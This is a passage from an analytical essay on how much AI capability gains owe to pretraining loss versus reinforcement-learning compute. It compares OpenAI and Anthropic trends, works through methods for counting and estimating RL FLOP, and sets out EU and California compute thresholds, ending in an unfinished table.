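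The qualification matters because RL suits mathematics and science problems best. About 10% of the benchmarks on which Epoch AI had scores for both kinds of model showed essentially no improvement. Scores were among the flattest on GeoBench, where a model guesses where someone took a photograph, and they also changed very little on a creative-writing benchmark. On most of the others, scores rose by more than 5 percentage points. An average over everything people use these models for would probably be below 10.

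Epoch AI also attributed the gain for Claude 3.7 Sonnet about equally to training and longer thinking. Since these gains multiply, an equal split of a tenfold gain is about threefold from each. That is a larger share for training than Ord found with the same pair of models. They probably differ partly because they counted different things as training. Epoch AI included all of the gain with Claude 3.7's thinking mode off, even though those answers were two to three times as long, whereas Ord kept the length fixed.

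The S-curve attributes all the improvement from one ordinary model to the next to compute, when some of it came from better pretraining methods. That makes the curve too steep, which in turn makes the CEG too small. The pairing of models is also partly guesswork, particularly GPT-4o with o3. Epoch AI could not repeat the exercise for most other developers because it had too few models from Qwen, DeepSeek and Grok to fit a curve, no compute estimates for Gemini, and no clear reasoning model in the Llama family.

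GPT-5 is some evidence that the effect was real and that OpenAI acted on it. According to a later Epoch AI article, OpenAI scaled up post-training for GPT-5 instead of pretraining a bigger model, and GPT-5 became the state of the art in August 2025 with less training compute than GPT-4.5.

### Two companies that sped up at different times

If large-scale RL raises capability, a developer's scores should rise faster once it adopts the method. The frontier as a whole did speed up in 2024. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score grew 90% faster from April 2024 than before. In another analysis, Epoch found that the frontier rose by 14 points a year from September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. April is five months too early for reasoning models to be the cause, but the scores are too sparse to date the change very precisely. METR's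 time horizons show a similar but smaller acceleration starting in October.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread of short posts, splits the trend by company in an entry written after METR's report on Anthropic. It finds that the 2024 acceleration was OpenAI's. Anthropic's scores kept to their old trend that year, then steepened in late 2025, also by a factor of about two. The frontier's two apparent doublings in speed were therefore one doubling by each company, more than a year apart.

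nostalgebraist asks why the second break should have a different cause from the first. Nobody attributed OpenAI's speed-up in 2024 to AI systems helping with research, because coding agents were not good enough then. Anthropic's could be the same effect of large-scale RL, arriving later. The rival explanation is that by late 2025 Claude had become useful enough to speed up Anthropic's own work. METR leans that way. According to EconoTimes, it thinks AI probably drove much of the gain in AECI scores, although it cited no decisive evidence. METR also says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

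The loss figures help identify the cause of the first break more than the second. OpenAI's loss was nearly flat in 2024, so better pretraining is a poor explanation for that speed-up, and RL with longer answers is the natural explanation. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.279 in February 2025 to 0.250 in April 2026, so better base models are a third possible cause of its speed-up, alongside RL and AI-assisted research. The timing is also a problem for nostalgebraist's explanation, because Anthropic released Claude 3.7, with its thinking mode and 7.6-point gain, in February 2025, well before the trend steepened. The explanation still works if Anthropic did relatively little RL at first and scaled it up later, but nobody outside the company can check that.

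The shape of the second break is also uncertain. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew the trend lines on METR's graph in several ways. One version, with a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models and a slope 1.63 times as steep afterwards, fits the data quite well. dprkay agrees with METR that a jump alone does not explain the data. A jump from a larger model would be mostly an effect of pretraining, which would leave a smaller acceleration for RL or AI assistance to explain.

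The fit depends on which explanation is right. If Anthropic only did more RL, its later models are further along the same curve. If AI assistance improved its methods, each FLOP adds more capability than it used to, so the later models are on a higher curve, and fitting one curve to all the models would overstate how much compute alone raises capability.

### OpenAI's loss since early 2026

The evidence so far makes capability look only weakly tied to pretraining, but the same OpenAI data also contain the best argument against stopping at that conclusion. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham left out OpenAI's unreleased internal model and fitted two straight lines to the other models' losses, with a bend in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the bend and about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on how one draws the lines, and METR gives a range of roughly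 4 to 10, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll (*METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). At the newer rate, the loss would fall in about two months by as much as the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5.

Neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index, MCI, bends at the same point. OpenAI's scores accelerated in 2024, when the loss was nearly flat, and its loss accelerated in 2026 with no matching change in the scores. METR's hypothesis, as Techkoll describes it, is that models differ both in the quality of their base models and in how well they turn extra output tokens into better results, and that OpenAI's progress has shifted between the two. Neither index limits how many tokens a model can use, so either kind of gain raises the score. METR presents this hypothesis in a note that had less review than its research reports.

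Before relying on the seven, we should ask whether the acceleration is real. Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits the held-out dataset is small. A series that uses only one company's code is certainly exposed to such problems. For example, if OpenAI had started to train on more code in a similar style, the loss on that dataset would have fallen faster than the model improved in general.

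Anthropic's losses are a partial check, since they come from different data. They fell by 0.034 in the almost two years from Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then more than twice as fast from Mythos Preview in April 2026 to an internal model in November, by 0.025 in seven months. This comparison slightly exaggerates the speedup, because the last model is unreleased while the others are dated by their release. METR also sees a faster fall at Anthropic in 2026, though a less clear one, and says that part of the contrast comes from how flat OpenAI's loss had been before. Two companies are unlikely to have the same artefact at the same time, so pretraining probably did accelerate somewhat.

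gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, accepts the numbers and offers a duller explanation for them. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. The bend coincides with Spud, a model from around March 2026 that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By then the company also had far more computing power than its earlier pretraining runs had used. Once it had fixed its problems, it could release the delayed improvements together and scale up quickly. gw does not claim to know that this is what happened, only that it is the null hypothesis and that METR should have included it.

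If gw is right, the average over the whole period is a better guide than either slope. The loss fell from 0.904 for GPT-4o in May 2024 to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, or about 0.057 a year. That is between two and three times the old rate, well below seven times.

On any of these accounts, OpenAI's pretraining barely changed in 2024 and most of 2025, then changed a great deal in 2026. An input that hardly varies cannot explain much of the variation in the output, however strong its effect, so the weak relationship between loss and capability does not show that loss matters little. The o1 and o3 comparisons show that RL, with the longer answers it makes useful, can raise scores a lot at a fixed loss, but they provide almost no evidence about what a large fall in loss would do. Among the older OpenAI models in the table, only GPT-4.5 provides any, and it scored 10 points higher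 than GPT-4o.

In 2026 the loss did vary, and the scores went with it. These are the Anthropic models for which 机器之心 gives both figures, in order of loss:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
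| Internal model, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

In 20 of the 21 possible pairs, the model with the lower loss has the higher score. In the remaining pair, the August internal model has a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but scored slightly below it. From this table alone, capability would appear to follow pretraining very closely.

According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), Pachocki similarly associates a loss of about 0.76 in OpenAI's models with the first groundbreaking results in mathematics, and expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by thezvi, responded that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

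RL presumably grew across the 2026 models too, but Anthropic has not published how much each of them had. If it rose with every generation, a table like this one can't show whether the gains came from pretraining, RL or both. Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 are the closest to a controlled pair, since they differ by 4.7 points but by only 0.002 in loss. An analyst would need some figure for the newer models' RL compute to learn more from them.

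## Counting reinforcement-learning compute

Anyone can calculate the compute used in an RL run with a few multiplications if the developer has described the run in enough detail. Developers almost never publish that much detail about recent frontier models. Starting with a documented run is still useful because it shows which missing details matter most when an analyst has to guess.

### The formula

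Write $D_{\text{RL}}$ for the number of tokens in all the rollouts of a run:

$$D_{\text{RL}} = \text{steps} \times \text{prompts per step} \times \text{rollouts per prompt} \times \text{tokens per rollout}$$

For a model with $N$ parameters, RL compute is then about

$$C_{\text{RL}} \approx (2 + 6)\,N D_{\text{RL}}$$

Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter. The update takes about another 6, as in pretraining, because it runs the finished rollout through the network again. A rollout token therefore takes about a third more compute than a pretraining token.

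Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, count compute this way for small language models trained to play chess. They raise the total from 8 to 10 FLOP per parameter and token because the reference model, an earlier copy used to limit how far the trained model drifts, also has to process every rollout. If a separate model with $M$ parameters grades the rollouts, it adds about $2M$ FLOP for every token it processes.

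Rollout length is the average, although papers often report only the maximum. It includes the prompt, which the network has to read, and any text that a tool sends back. $N$ is the number of active parameters. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Khatri and colleagues also trained a Llama 4 mixture of experts, for which $N$ should be the 17 billion active parameters, not the much larger total.

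The formula leaves out most of the compute used by attention, the part of the network that relates each token to the earlier ones. Attention uses more compute per token as the text gets longer. For a typical model with 8 billion parameters, it adds perhaps 10 to 20% to the formula's total when rollouts are 10,000 tokens long. At 100,000 tokens, it could use more compute than everything else combined.

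The formula can also overstate compute. Some recipes drop a group before the update if all its rollouts earned the same reward. If only a fraction $f$ of the rollout tokens reaches the update, the multiplier falls from 8 to $2 + 6f$. Khatri and colleagues generated 1,280 rollouts per step when testing two rival recipes, and had more than 768 left after dropping such groups. At $f = 0.6$ the multiplier is 5.6, so the formula would overstate compute by about 40%.

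### An 8-billion-parameter run

Khatri and colleagues' longest run trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems for 7,400 steps. Their default was 48 prompts per step with 16 rollouts each, or 768 rollouts. They do not report the average length, but the limit was about 14,000 tokens of output, so 10,000 is a reasonable guess. These numbers give

$$7{,}400 \times 768 \times 10{,}000 \times (8 \times 10^9) \times 8 \approx 3.6 \times 10^{21} \text{ FLOP}.$$

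However, the longest run did not use the default batch. The paper's main text gives its batch size as 2,048 prompts, which at 16 rollouts each would be 32,768 rollouts per step. The correct figure is probably 2,048 rollouts, or 128 prompts. Elsewhere the paper lists 2,048 alongside 768, which is a number of rollouts, and describes the larger batch as 2.5 times the usual size. At 2,048 prompts per step, the run would also have made about 290 passes through its roughly 52,000 training problems, compared with 18 at 128 prompts.

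The corrected count is

$$7{,}400 \times 2{,}048 \times 10{,}000 \times (8 \times 10^9) \times 8 \approx 9.7 \times 10^{21} \text{ FLOP}.$$

This estimate would halve if rollouts averaged 5,000 tokens, and rise to about $1.4 \times 10^{22}$ if they all reached the limit. If the word "prompts" in the paper is literal, the count would be 16 times the original estimate, or about $1.6 \times 10^{23}$.

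The running time does not settle which rollout count is right. Khatri and colleagues' ordinary runs took about 1.5 GPU-hours per step, where a GPU-hour is one hour on one of the processors used for training. The longest run took 13.5 GPU-hours per step, nine times as much, for either 2.7 or 43 times as many rollouts. Rollouts were longer on average with the larger batch, which fits the smaller number better, but that number would require them to be more than three times as long, which is hard to believe under the same length limit.

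### GPU-hours, FLOP and money

The run took 100,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips. In guidelines for the EU's AI Act, the European Commission (2025) uses a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second for the older and slower H100. Even at that speed, 100,000 hours could deliver

$$100{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times (9.89 \times 10^{14}) \approx 3.6 \times 10^{23} \text{ FLOP}.$$

The corrected count is only 2.7% of this, and an even smaller share of what GB200s could compute. The Commission's worked examples assume 50% for ordinary training.

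Most of the gap probably comes from generation. A model generates a rollout one token at a time, and for each token the GPU must fetch the parameters from memory. When the GPU is generating only a few rollouts at once, fetching takes far longer than the arithmetic. It can share one fetch among many rollouts, but it must also store and reread data on each rollout's earlier tokens, so fewer rollouts fit in memory when they are long. During the update, all the tokens already exist, so the GPU can process them together.

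Khatri and colleagues used 64 of their 80 GPUs to generate rollouts and the other 16 to update the model. By the formula, generation is only a quarter of the arithmetic, so each GPU that updated the model did about 12 times as much arithmetic per hour as one that generated rollouts.

GPUs also spend time waiting. In the older arrangement, generation and updating take turns, and a few long rollouts can delay the whole batch. Khatri and colleagues got better results for the same GPU time by letting the generators run continuously and sending them new parameters after every update. Even then, the updating GPUs had to wait whenever they got eight steps ahead. Another recipe replaces dropped prompts with new ones. Khatri and colleagues used a larger batch instead, because each generator in their code had a fixed share of the prompts, and some would have sat idle while others found replacements.

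These losses make the RL share of training depend on the unit. If the same 8-billion-parameter model were pretrained on 15 trillion tokens (an invented figure), pretraining would use $7.2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, and RL would be 1.3% of the two stages' total. At half the H100's peak, pretraining would take about 404,000 GPU-hours. Adding RL's 100,000 makes RL 20% of the total. On faster chips, pretraining would take fewer hours and the RL share would be larger. If the developer generated rollouts on older chips that rent for half the price, RL would be 13% of the rental bill, excluding the cost of writing tasks or running the programs that check answers.

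Published figures for DeepSeek's R1-Zero also differ a lot. Khatri and colleagues put its RL at 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of pretraining compute, while Epoch AI puts it at one-fifth. The choice of unit may not explain the whole gap, but neither percentage is much use without knowing how it was calculated.

FLOP are the better unit for the fit because pretraining compute is already in FLOP. GPU-hours would also work if every model's RL used the hardware equally efficiently, because a constant conversion factor changes only the height of the curve, $a$, not the effect of RL, $c$. That assumption looks doubtful for a developer that spends two years improving its RL software. If each GPU-hour delivers three times as much arithmetic by the end, GPU-hours understate the growth in RL compute by about half an order of magnitude.

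GPU-hours are better than FLOP for tracking how a company uses its hardware. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log all their compute in GPU-hours and label each workload, for example as research, monitoring or serving customers. A complete log would include failed experiments, which a count for one finished model leaves out. Converting the hours to FLOP would require a separate efficiency figure for each type of work.

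### What belongs in the count

The formula covers one successful RL run, but developers also use compute for work that prepares for the run, supports it or replaces part of it. An analyst needs to apply the same rule about what to count to every model, and should list doubtful items separately so that anyone can add them back.

RL compute should include running the grading model, because the update uses its grades. Training the grading model is better listed separately, because the same model may be used for several releases. Supervised fine-tuning on model-written reasoning is also better listed separately. Before RL, Khatri and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter model on 32 billion tokens of such text, counting repeats. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, that took $1.5 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, about a sixth as much as the RL run.

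Generating the fine-tuning text can take more compute than the fine-tuning itself. Suppose a model writes ten solutions of equal length to each problem and then trains on the best one. For each token it trains on, it uses 20 FLOP per parameter for generation and 6 for training. This is close to RL, since the model makes several attempts and learns from the successful one. Leaving out generation would make two very similar methods appear to differ greatly in compute. Synthetic data for pretraining raises the same issue. For Microsoft's phi-4, Epoch AI estimates that generating the data took about 25% of the pretraining budget.

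Distillation is the hardest case. As Epoch AI points out, it uses compute to train the student, to train the teacher and to generate the teacher's outputs. The outputs are much like other synthetic data, so the compute to generate them should count. The teacher's training should probably be excluded, because the training of a teacher with ten students would otherwise be counted ten times. But excluding it makes the students look remarkably efficient. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. An analyst should therefore mark distilled models and check whether the fit changes without them.

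The count should also exclude abandoned runs and exploratory experiments, which may lead to a better recipe but do not produce the finished model's parameters. Evaluation should be excluded for the same reason, and it usually uses little compute. Khatri and colleagues tested their model every 100 steps with 16 attempts at each of 1,000 problems, which would have added about 2% to the FLOP of the longest run.

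Tools and simulators mostly run on CPUs, so they add to the model's FLOP only through the text it reads from them. They can still add a lot to the cost, and to GPU-hours if GPUs wait for a program to finish. Continued pretraining between releases counts toward the later model's pretraining compute. If the later model starts from parameters already trained with RL, that earlier RL counts toward its RL compute.

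The choice of what to count can change the total more than any factor in the formula. The next table starts from the 8-billion-parameter run and adds other items one at a time. Khatri and colleagues used programs to check answers, so the grading model is hypothetical, and so is the teacher. The experiments item covers the remaining 300,000 or so GPU-hours of their study, assuming the same FLOP per GPU-hour as the longest run.

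| Item | FLOP added | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Generating rollouts and updating | $9.7 \times 10^{21}$ | $9.7 \times 10^{21}$ |
| Supervised fine-tuning on 32 billion tokens | $1.5 \times 10^{21}$ | $1.1 \times 10^{22}$ |
| A 70-billion-parameter model that grades every rollout | $2.1 \times 10^{22}$ | $3.2 \times 10^{22}$ |
| Other experiments in the study | $2.9 \times 10^{22}$ | $6.2 \times 10^{22}$ |
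| Training a teacher with $10^{24}$ FLOP | $1.0 \times 10^{24}$ | $1.1 \times 10^{24}$ |

The total rises about sixfold without the teacher's compute and more than a hundredfold with it. Even though a grader only processes text, one nine times the size of the model it grades uses twice as much compute as the run itself.

As with the choice of units, counting more kinds of computation as RL compute does little harm to the fit if it multiplies every model's total by about the same factor. A factor that changes partway through the series can distort the fit. For example, if a developer adds a large grading model in its third generation and the analyst doesn't count that model's compute, the later models will seem to get more from each FLOP than they did.

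### The European and Californian rules

Lawmakers who regulate models by training compute have to draw the same boundary. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) sets its threshold at $10^{26}$ integer or floating-point operations.

The European Commission's general rule for systemic-risk models is to count all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, with a list of exceptions. SB 53's only sentence on what to include covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.

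| Compute used for | European Commission's guidelines | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| RL | Counted under the general rule | Named |
| Fine-tuning | Counted | Named |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counted, including discarded samples | Not mentioned |
| Generating public synthetic data | Exempt | Not mentioned |
| Training a teacher | Exempt | Not mentioned |
| Training a reward model | Exempt | Not mentioned |
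| Evaluations and failed experiments | Exempt | Not mentioned |

The guidelines do not mention rollouts by name, but rollouts probably count because they resemble private synthetic data, in that a model writes text and then trains on it. A developer that generates 100 samples of such data and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. Running a reward model probably counts too, since the exemption covers only training it. On this reading, the Commission's rule would include the first three rows of the earlier example, or $3.2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. SB 53 clearly covers the first two rows, or $1.1 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, but it may not cover the third, because it is unclear whether "reinforcement learning" includes running a separate grader.

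For models without systemic risk, the Commission counts only compute that contributes directly to parameter updates. A developer could argue that this excludes generation, which would lower the RL count in the example by a quarter.

The guidelines also allow developers to choose their method, as long as they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30%. They can count operations from the model's architecture, as above, or estimate them from hardware:

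$$C = \text{GPUs} \times \text{seconds} \times \text{peak speed} \times \text{utilisation}$$

For RL, the result depends almost entirely on the last factor, utilisation. Using the 50% from the Commission's examples for the 100,000-hour run would give $1.8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, 18 times the count from architecture. Measuring utilisation helps only if the developer measures how much arithmetic the GPUs do as a share of their peak. Common monitoring software reports how much of the time a GPU is busy, which can be close to 100% during generation even when the GPU is doing very little arithmetic.

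Epoch AI argues that rules like these miss much of the compute behind a model's abilities. The Commission's treatment of synthetic data answers part of this criticism, but Epoch AI also objects to the exemptions for teacher models and reward models. Epoch AI describes a case that is difficult under any rule, in which the developer of Kimi K2 used models to generate whole training environments, including tools, tasks and grading criteria. Epoch AI's own compute estimates leave out synthetic data, so they follow a narrower rule than the Commission's.

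Adding more items to the count would not fully solve the problem, because nobody knows how much capability a FLOP of grading or data generation adds compared with a FLOP of pretraining. Epoch AI accepts that compute still has advantages for regulation, since developers decide roughly how much to use before training and auditors can check it afterwards. It suggests using compute to identify models that deserve scrutiny, not to predict precisely what they can do. According to the California State Assembly, the state's Department of Technology may advise the Legislature on changing which developers the law covers.

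Anthropic's figure of $10^{26}$ FLOP includes RL and other post-training, which brings it close to SB 53's wording. But the clarification that backslashN relays does not mention private synthetic data, so the same models could have higher totals under the Commission's rule.

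## Estimating reinforcement-learning compute that a developer has not reported

Outsiders trying to fill in the counting formula usually have only a partial figure, such as a number of GPU-hours, a ratio between two models or a chart without units. The table below lists several. "Reported" means the developer published the number, "inferred" means someone calculated it from published details, and "hinted" means it comes from a remark or chart that the developer never fully explained.

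Several of the figures come from Epoch AI, which surveyed what developers had disclosed about reasoning training by the spring of 2025. Two papers from 2026 add recorded hours. *Correctness vs Efficiency* describes research runs in RL for programming, and *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* describes Evon, a model for Indian languages. The entry for Composer 1.5, Cursor's coding model, comes from Digital Applied's marketing blog post *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), which relays a disclosure by Cursor.

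Where a developer published only GPU-hours, the FLOP column assumes that each GPU has a peak of $9.89 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP per second and runs at 5 to 20% utilisation. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* uses the same utilisation range for RL and 15 to 35% for pretraining.

| Model or run | Evidence on RL compute | FLOP | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | About 100,000 H800-hours, 3.75% of pretraining | $2$ to $7 \times 10^{22}$ | Hours reported, FLOP inferred |
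| DeepSeek-R1 | About 2 trillion tokens, 20% of pretraining | $6 \times 10^{23}$ | Inferred |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | 140,000 H100-hours | $2.5 \times 10^{22}$ to $10^{23}$ | Hours reported, FLOP inferred |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 90 steps of 512 rollouts | Under $10^{20}$ | Settings reported, FLOP inferred |
| 32-billion-parameter run in *Correctness vs Efficiency* | About 11,000 H100-hours | $2$ to $8 \times 10^{21}$ | Hours reported, FLOP inferred |
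| Evon | 763 H200-hours | $1$ to $5 \times 10^{20}$ | Hours reported, FLOP inferred |
| Composer 1.5 | More than the pretraining of its base model | Unknown | Ratio reported, second-hand |
| OpenAI's o1 to o3 | Tenfold increase | Unknown | Hinted |
| xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4 | Similar increase | Unknown | Hinted |

The FLOP figures span about four orders of magnitude, which nobody could have guessed from benchmark scores. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra scored about as well as o1 and R1, and that Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning also had impressive scores. Before RL, Nvidia used supervised fine-tuning on reasoning written by R1, and Microsoft did the same with reasoning written by OpenAI's o3-mini. Evon's developers used about 17,200 GPU-hours for fine-tuning and 763 for RL. So a model that reasons well may have had very little RL of its own. Inferring RL compute from scores would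 also be circular, because the analyst wants to use that compute to explain the scores.

### Stated ratios and unlabelled charts

The tenfold increase from o1 to o3 comes from a graph in OpenAI's broadcast, which plots AIME accuracy against a compute axis that OpenAI didn't explain. Epoch AI argues that the axis must show RL compute rather than total compute, because the earliest version of o1 on the graph used about one ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still solved around 25% of the problems. A model trained with so little compute, including pretraining, would solve hardly any. That seems right, but it leaves open whether OpenAI counted the compute used for grading, discarded rollouts or synthetic data.

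According to Digital Applied, Cursor scaled up RL by a factor of 20 on the same pretrained base to make Composer 1.5, and used more compute for RL than had gone into pretraining the base. If the factor of 20 is relative to the previous Composer, that model's RL must have taken more than 5% of the pretraining compute. Comparing two models with the same base and a known ratio of RL compute is close to the experiment that outsiders would like to run. Digital Applied also argues that post-training now takes more compute than pretraining at frontier laboratories generally. One of its examples is DeepSeek-R1, which is an odd choice given the shares in the table.

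A ratio of two models' compute read from a chart is probably accurate to within a factor of 1.5 if the axis measures what it seems to measure. To estimate either model's compute in FLOP, the analyst also needs an absolute figure for one of them, and any error in that figure carries over in full to the estimate for the other.

### GPU-hours times utilisation

If a developer has published its GPU-hours, an analyst can use the European Commission's hardware formula. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same peak speed. At 10% utilisation, the 100,000 GPU-hours used to train R1-Zero would deliver $3.6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP.

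R1-Zero is a useful test because DeepSeek-AI also published the number of rollouts, about 5.3 million. Its base model, DeepSeek-V3, uses about 37 billion parameters for each token. If the rollouts averaged 8,000 tokens, which is a guess, the counting formula gives

$$8 \times (3.7 \times 10^{10}) \times (5.3 \times 10^{6}) \times 8{,}000 \approx 1.3 \times 10^{22} \text{ FLOP}.$$

This corresponds to a utilisation of about 3.5%, a little below Epoch AI's range. The 8-billion-parameter mathematics run that Khatri and colleagues described was also below the range, at 2.7% of the H100's peak. Long rollouts may be less efficient than the range allows. When the hours are known, estimates typically seem to be off by a factor of about three in either direction.

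An estimate of RL compute will be too high if it assumes a utilisation suited to pretraining. For Llama-Nemotron Ultra, Epoch AI originally assumed 30%, which gave $1.5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. For the same number of GPU-hours, the utilisation range it later adopted for RL gives between a sixth and two-thirds of that figure.

The estimate for R1 shows how much less reliable estimates become without reported hours. Ege Erdil, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, put R1's reasoning training at about 2 trillion tokens and $6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. Even if every rollout in R1-Zero's training had reached the length limit, the run would have generated only about 0.21 trillion tokens, a tenth of Erdil's figure. R1 had its own RL training, so its total could differ, but it would have to be at least about ten times R1-Zero's for the estimate to be right, which looks unlikely. Overestimating the tokens probably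 also explains most of the difference between the two circulating figures for RL compute as a share of pretraining compute, 20% and 3.75%.

### Clusters and budgets as upper bounds

If a developer has published no GPU-hours, the size of its cluster gives a rough upper limit on its RL compute. Suppose a company has 100,000 H100s and releases a new model four months after the last one. The cluster could supply about 290 million GPU-hours in that time, which at 20% utilisation is $2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. The new model's RL could not have used more than this if the company rented no other machines and began the RL after the previous release, but either assumption could be wrong. The limit is also very loose, because the same GPUs have to run experiments, train other models and serve customers.

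Spending figures have similar problems, and the price of compute is also uncertain. Epoch AI assumes 1.50 to 3.00 dollars per GPU-hour. Given those prices and its range for utilisation, a dollar buys between $6 \times 10^{16}$ and $5 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP of RL compute, so the estimate spans a factor of eight even when the RL budget is known exactly. The million dollars that Amodei mentioned in January 2025 would buy between $6 \times 10^{22}$ and $5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP.

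Usually only a company's total budget is public. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly 10 billion dollars in the third quarter of 2026. At 2 dollars per GPU-hour and 10% utilisation, that would pay for $1.8 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP of RL. But according to Anthropic, most of the year's Claude models each took less than $10^{26}$ FLOP in total. A $10^{26}$ FLOP training run would cost about 220 million dollars if it were all pretraining at 25% utilisation, or about 560 million if it were all RL at 10%, which is a small part of one quarter's spending in either case.

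Much of the rest is spent on serving customers, but even research budgets are a poor guide to the compute used for a single model. Epoch AI compared OpenAI with two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their research spending when they prepared to go public. At all three, final training runs made up less than half of the compute spending on research and development. An analyst who assigns the whole research budget to released models will therefore overestimate their training compute by more than a factor of two, and will still have to separate RL from pretraining.

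### Model size from price and speed

Another approach is to guess the model's size and multiply it by a plausible number of rollout tokens. The price of input tokens gives some idea of size, because processing one takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter. If computing a token costs the developer $k$ dollars and a dollar buys $F$ FLOP, then

$$N \approx \frac{kF}{2}.$$

Anthropic charges 5 dollars per million input tokens for its recent Opus models. Suppose 0.57 dollars of this pays for computing, on chips that rent for 1.23 dollars an hour and have a peak speed of $1.3 \times 10^{15}$ 8-bit operations per second. At 60% utilisation, a dollar buys about $2.3 \times 10^{18}$ operations, and the model would have about 650 billion active parameters. At 40% utilisation, it would have 430 billion. If computing cost a full dollar at 60% utilisation, it would have 1.1 trillion. Outsiders see only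 the price, so they have to guess both the profit margin and the utilisation.

The speed at which a model generates text gives a second estimate of its size, since a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory to generate text. Developers can speed up generation by spreading a model over more chips or by having it predict several tokens at once. A model that produces three tokens for each reading of its parameters would look a third of its actual size.

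Model size alone is a poor guide to pretraining compute, because developers often train small models on extra text. Epoch AI gives the example of Llama 3 70B, which took much more training compute than Llama 2 70B at the same size. RL compute depends more directly on size through the counting formula, but the formula also requires the number of rollouts, which is nearly a guess for closed models. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments, meaning settings with their own tasks and rewards, but this is consistent with almost any number of rollouts. For a model with 450 billion active parameters and 20,000 tokens per rollout, 10 million rollouts would take $7 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP and a billion would take $7 \times 10^{25}$. Analysts should expect a tenfold error in either direction.

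### A worked estimate for o3

For o3, the most usable evidence is the tenfold ratio to o1. The estimate starts from a documented model of similar ability, moves from there to o1, and then applies the ratio:

$$C_{\text{o3}} = C_{\text{R1-Zero}} \times \frac{C_{\text{o1}}}{C_{\text{R1-Zero}}} \times \frac{C_{\text{o3}}}{C_{\text{o1}}}$$

1. For R1-Zero, the two calculations above gave $3.6 \times 10^{22}$ and $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. A middle value is $2 \times 10^{22}$, uncertain by a factor of 2 either way.
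2. R1-Zero and o1 had similar AIME scores, but Epoch AI thinks that o1 was probably the larger model because it cost much more to run. It isn't clear which company trained more efficiently. DeepSeek had less compute and more reason to economise, while OpenAI had reportedly worked on reasoning models since 2023. Five times R1-Zero's compute is a reasonable guess for o1, uncertain by a factor of 10.
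3. The chart puts o3 at 10 times o1, uncertain by a factor of 1.5.

The central estimate is $2 \times 10^{22} \times 5 \times 10 = 10^{24}$ FLOP. If the three errors are independent, they combine as squares of logarithms:

$$\sqrt{(\log_{10} 2)^2 + (\log_{10} 10)^2 + (\log_{10} 1.5)^2} \approx 1.06$$

That is a factor of about 11, so the range runs from roughly $10^{23}$ to $10^{25}$ FLOP. Nearly all of the width comes from the comparison of o1 with R1-Zero. Halving the error in the estimate of DeepSeek's utilisation would barely narrow the range.

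The earliest o1 on OpenAI's chart can be used to check this range. It had about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute, or $10^{19}$ FLOP at the bottom of the range. For a model with 100 billion active parameters (another guess) and short answers of 2,000 tokens, that is enough for about 6,000 rollouts, or 12 steps of the size used for R1-Zero. Twelve steps seem too few to raise the AIME score from GPT-4o's 12% to 25%. The central estimate gives about 120 steps, which is more believable. The true figure is therefore more likely to be in the middle or upper part of the range.

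A hundredfold range is still wider than the tenfold difference in reinforcement-learning compute between o1 and o3. That ratio is much better known than either amount, which is of some use in fitting the curve.

### Anthropic's disclosure as a test

Outside estimates seldom meet a figure from the developer, so Anthropic's limit of $10^{26}$ FLOP for most of its 2026 models is a rare opportunity to check one. Vladimir Nesov, who writes on LessWrong about AI hardware and model sizes, had estimated that the Opus 4 models began with $3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP of pretraining. In a reply to backslashN, Nesov accepted that some Opus models were probably below $10^{26}$, most likely versions 4.5 to 4.8, and revised the estimate:

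| Assumption about Opus 4 models | Earlier | Revised |
|---|---|---|
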